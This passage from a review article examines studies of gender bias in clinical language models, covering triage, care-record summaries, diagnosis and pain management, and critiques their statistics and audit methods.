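*Hurtful Words* attributes the shift to the male majority in the notes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score is supposed to remove any general preference for male words. Men are about 56% of all patients in the database. Relative to that baseline, high blood pressure doesn't lean male in the notes and mental illness leans female, yet both lean male in the model. Either the score doesn't fully remove the general preference, or the model learned something that patient counts don't capture.

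These figures also allow a rough comparison of a corpus-level measure (the share of men) and a model-level measure (the later score) on the same hospital notes. Their correlation across the eight topics is about 0.58. With so few topics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.91, so this is only weak evidence that the two measures agree.

The researchers then built classifiers for 57 tasks, which included predicting death in hospital and a range of diagnoses. They kept the language model fixed and trained a small network on its output, so the classifiers had less opportunity than usual to overwrite what the model had learned. These are the numbers of tasks with a significant gap between women and men, before and after an attempt to debias the model:

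| Measure | Original model | Of these, higher for men | Debiased model | Of these, higher for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of true cases found) | 13 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly ruled out) | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Parity (share of all patients flagged) | 25 | 9 | 25 | 9 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant gaps in 57 independent tests, so some of these are probably real. The recall gaps matter most for diagnosis, and in eight of the 13 the classifier missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. *Hurtful Words* suggests that women may have more complex combinations of illnesses, which would make each illness harder to predict. The diagnoses used as the correct answers came from billing codes, which can be wrong or biased.

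### Two ways to debias a medical model

The debiased model in the table was trained with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict the patient's gender from the embeddings and the language model is adjusted to make those predictions fail. This removed four recall gaps but no specificity or parity gaps. A new classifier could still recover information about gender from the debiased embeddings, much as Gonen and Goldberg found after debiasing by projection.

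Removing all information about gender from the embeddings might have been worse. A classifier based on them would then flag the same share of women as of men, even for multiple sclerosis, where the risk differs threefold between the two groups.

*Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* describes a method, TeDi-BERT, that instead keeps gender information and is meant to improve how a model represents information about women. It relies on the fact that clinical trials have gradually included more women. A second network predicts whether a trial's abstract is from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018, and training makes the language model's representations of the older abstracts more like those of the newer ones.

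The researchers tested the embeddings on predicting which patients would return to intensive care or die within 30 days. AUROC rose from 0.62 with a model trained normally on trial abstracts to 0.64 for women, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. For length of hospital stay, the average error fell from 4.62 to 4.56 days for women and from 4.60 to 4.54 for men. Predictions improved for both groups, but the gaps between women and men stayed the same. Men may have benefited just as much because old and new abstracts differ in many ways besides the number of women, including the drugs they test, and the second network can use any of these differences.

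### Summaries of care records

Audits of current systems mostly use gender-swap tests, which run a system twice on the same text with only the person's gender changed. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of records from a London council's care service for older people. He used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped copy of each record and kept 617 pairs that matched closely. Four models then summarised every version at six length settings.

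Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health when the person was a man. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. One man's summary listed treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for an otherwise identical woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

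Gemma mostly left out women's illnesses instead of inventing illnesses for men. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones across all the summaries. Gemma also used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes". Such phrases take up space in a short summary that could have gone to an illness.

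Rickman points out that care services allocate help by need, so a woman whose summary understates her illnesses might wait longer for help or get less of it. He didn't test how staff respond to the summaries. He also had to discard one of his measuring tools, a program that scores how positive a text is, because it gave the original records different scores when only gender changed.

### Urgency in the emergency department

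Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured decisions instead of descriptions. They created 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from real emergency records in Boston. The two versions differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a standard five-level scale. In a "blind" condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with neutral ones:

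| Model | Pairs with different ratings | The same, with gender hidden | Cases less urgent for the woman, per case less urgent for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews attribute differences in up to 5% of pairs to random variation and conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. The blind results suggest that 5% is too low for some of the models. The two versions in each pair should be identical once name, age, gender and pronouns are removed, yet DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still gave different responses to them about as often as before, or more often. The overall rates of disagreement for these three models are therefore poor evidence of gender bias.

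The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random variation should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. When gender was hidden, the two outcomes were equally common. This imbalance would be serious if it carried over to real care, though a nurse can also see the patient, whereas these models had only a short description.

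Instructing the models to ignore demographics did not work reliably. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12, and disagreement between Mistral's paired ratings rose from 12.7% to 34.3%.

### Sex in diagnosis

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex shouldn't affect the first steps of diagnosis. When the patient's sex was not stated and the models had to guess it, all four always answered "female" in psychiatry and "male" in cardiology.

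Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that prevalence can't explain this, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But a model that has to guess will be right most often if it always names the more common sex, so even a perfectly informed model could give the same answers. The 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so most specialties have only one case. When the models could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always declined and the others declined 58% to 84% of the time.

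Another experiment used prompts that stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for women and men differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases. Their average overlap was 0.66 to 0.78 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared diagnoses by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67, so the lists typically differed by about one diagnosis or less.

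Some of the difference between the lists is random. Overlap fell as the temperature setting rose (from 0.76 to 0.50 for GPT-4o mini), and the study doesn't report how much two sets of lists differ when the patient's sex stays the same. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from sex.

Models can also be inconsistent about whether a patient's gender matters. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) told models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. Across 117 cases, the correctness of a model's diagnosis stayed the same across the three roles more than 90% of the time. But Llama 3.1 8B was consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant in only 59% of cases, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4.1. A developer who relies on a model to separate medical information from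 bias should therefore check its answers under several prompts.

### Pain and the newest null results

Pain treatment is a likely place to find bias because pain has no objective marker. In one study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Young and Matthews (2026) cite these figures in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They looked for similar differences in 24 configurations of 17 models by varying only the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name, and measuring how much the models' answers changed.

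None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Differences in rated pain were all equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less certain. A smaller first experiment with four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so a gap like the 11-point one among human patients could have gone unnoticed. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

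A 2026 audit using dental X-rays, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, found no effect of the patient's sex in GPT-5.4 and small effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's prognoses were 0.043 points more favorable for women on a five-point scale, a difference that is statistically clear but unlikely to matter to a patient.

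These results contrast with the earlier literature. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed research published up to July 2024 and found that 15 of 16 studies reported gender bias. They warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Newer models may also be less biased, though in the triage results this varies by model and task.

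### Which measure would find which fault

The faults in these audits would show up in different measures:

| Fault | Word counts in the notes | Model scores | Gender-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More emotion words in notes about women | Yes | No | No |
| Misgendering in notes | Only some cases | No | No |
| A model that links high blood pressure with men | No | Yes | Only if it changes an answer |
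| Summaries that omit women's illnesses | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Lower urgency for women with the same symptoms | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| A larger share of ill women missed | No | No | Only if the stated gender causes it |

A word count could flag a note that uses both "he" and "she", but someone would have to read the note to learn which pronoun is right for the patient and whether the other refers to a relative. Word counts can also help with a gender-swap test. They were informative in Rickman's study because the original records were the same for both genders.

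Gender-swap tests come closest to checking whether a model treats like cases alike, provided that the auditor also measures random variation. But they can't detect what the record leaves out. If a doctor never wrote down a woman's chest pain, changing "she" to "he" won't restore it, and the model may give the same wrong answer for both versions. The tests also tend to exclude cases that make no sense with the gender changed. Rickman excluded records that mentioned mastectomies or domestic violence, and the triage study excluded pregnancy and prostate complaints, so neither can show how well a model works for those patients. To find that out, or to measure recall gaps like those in *Hurtful Words*, an auditor has to compare the system's answers with what was wrong with each patient.
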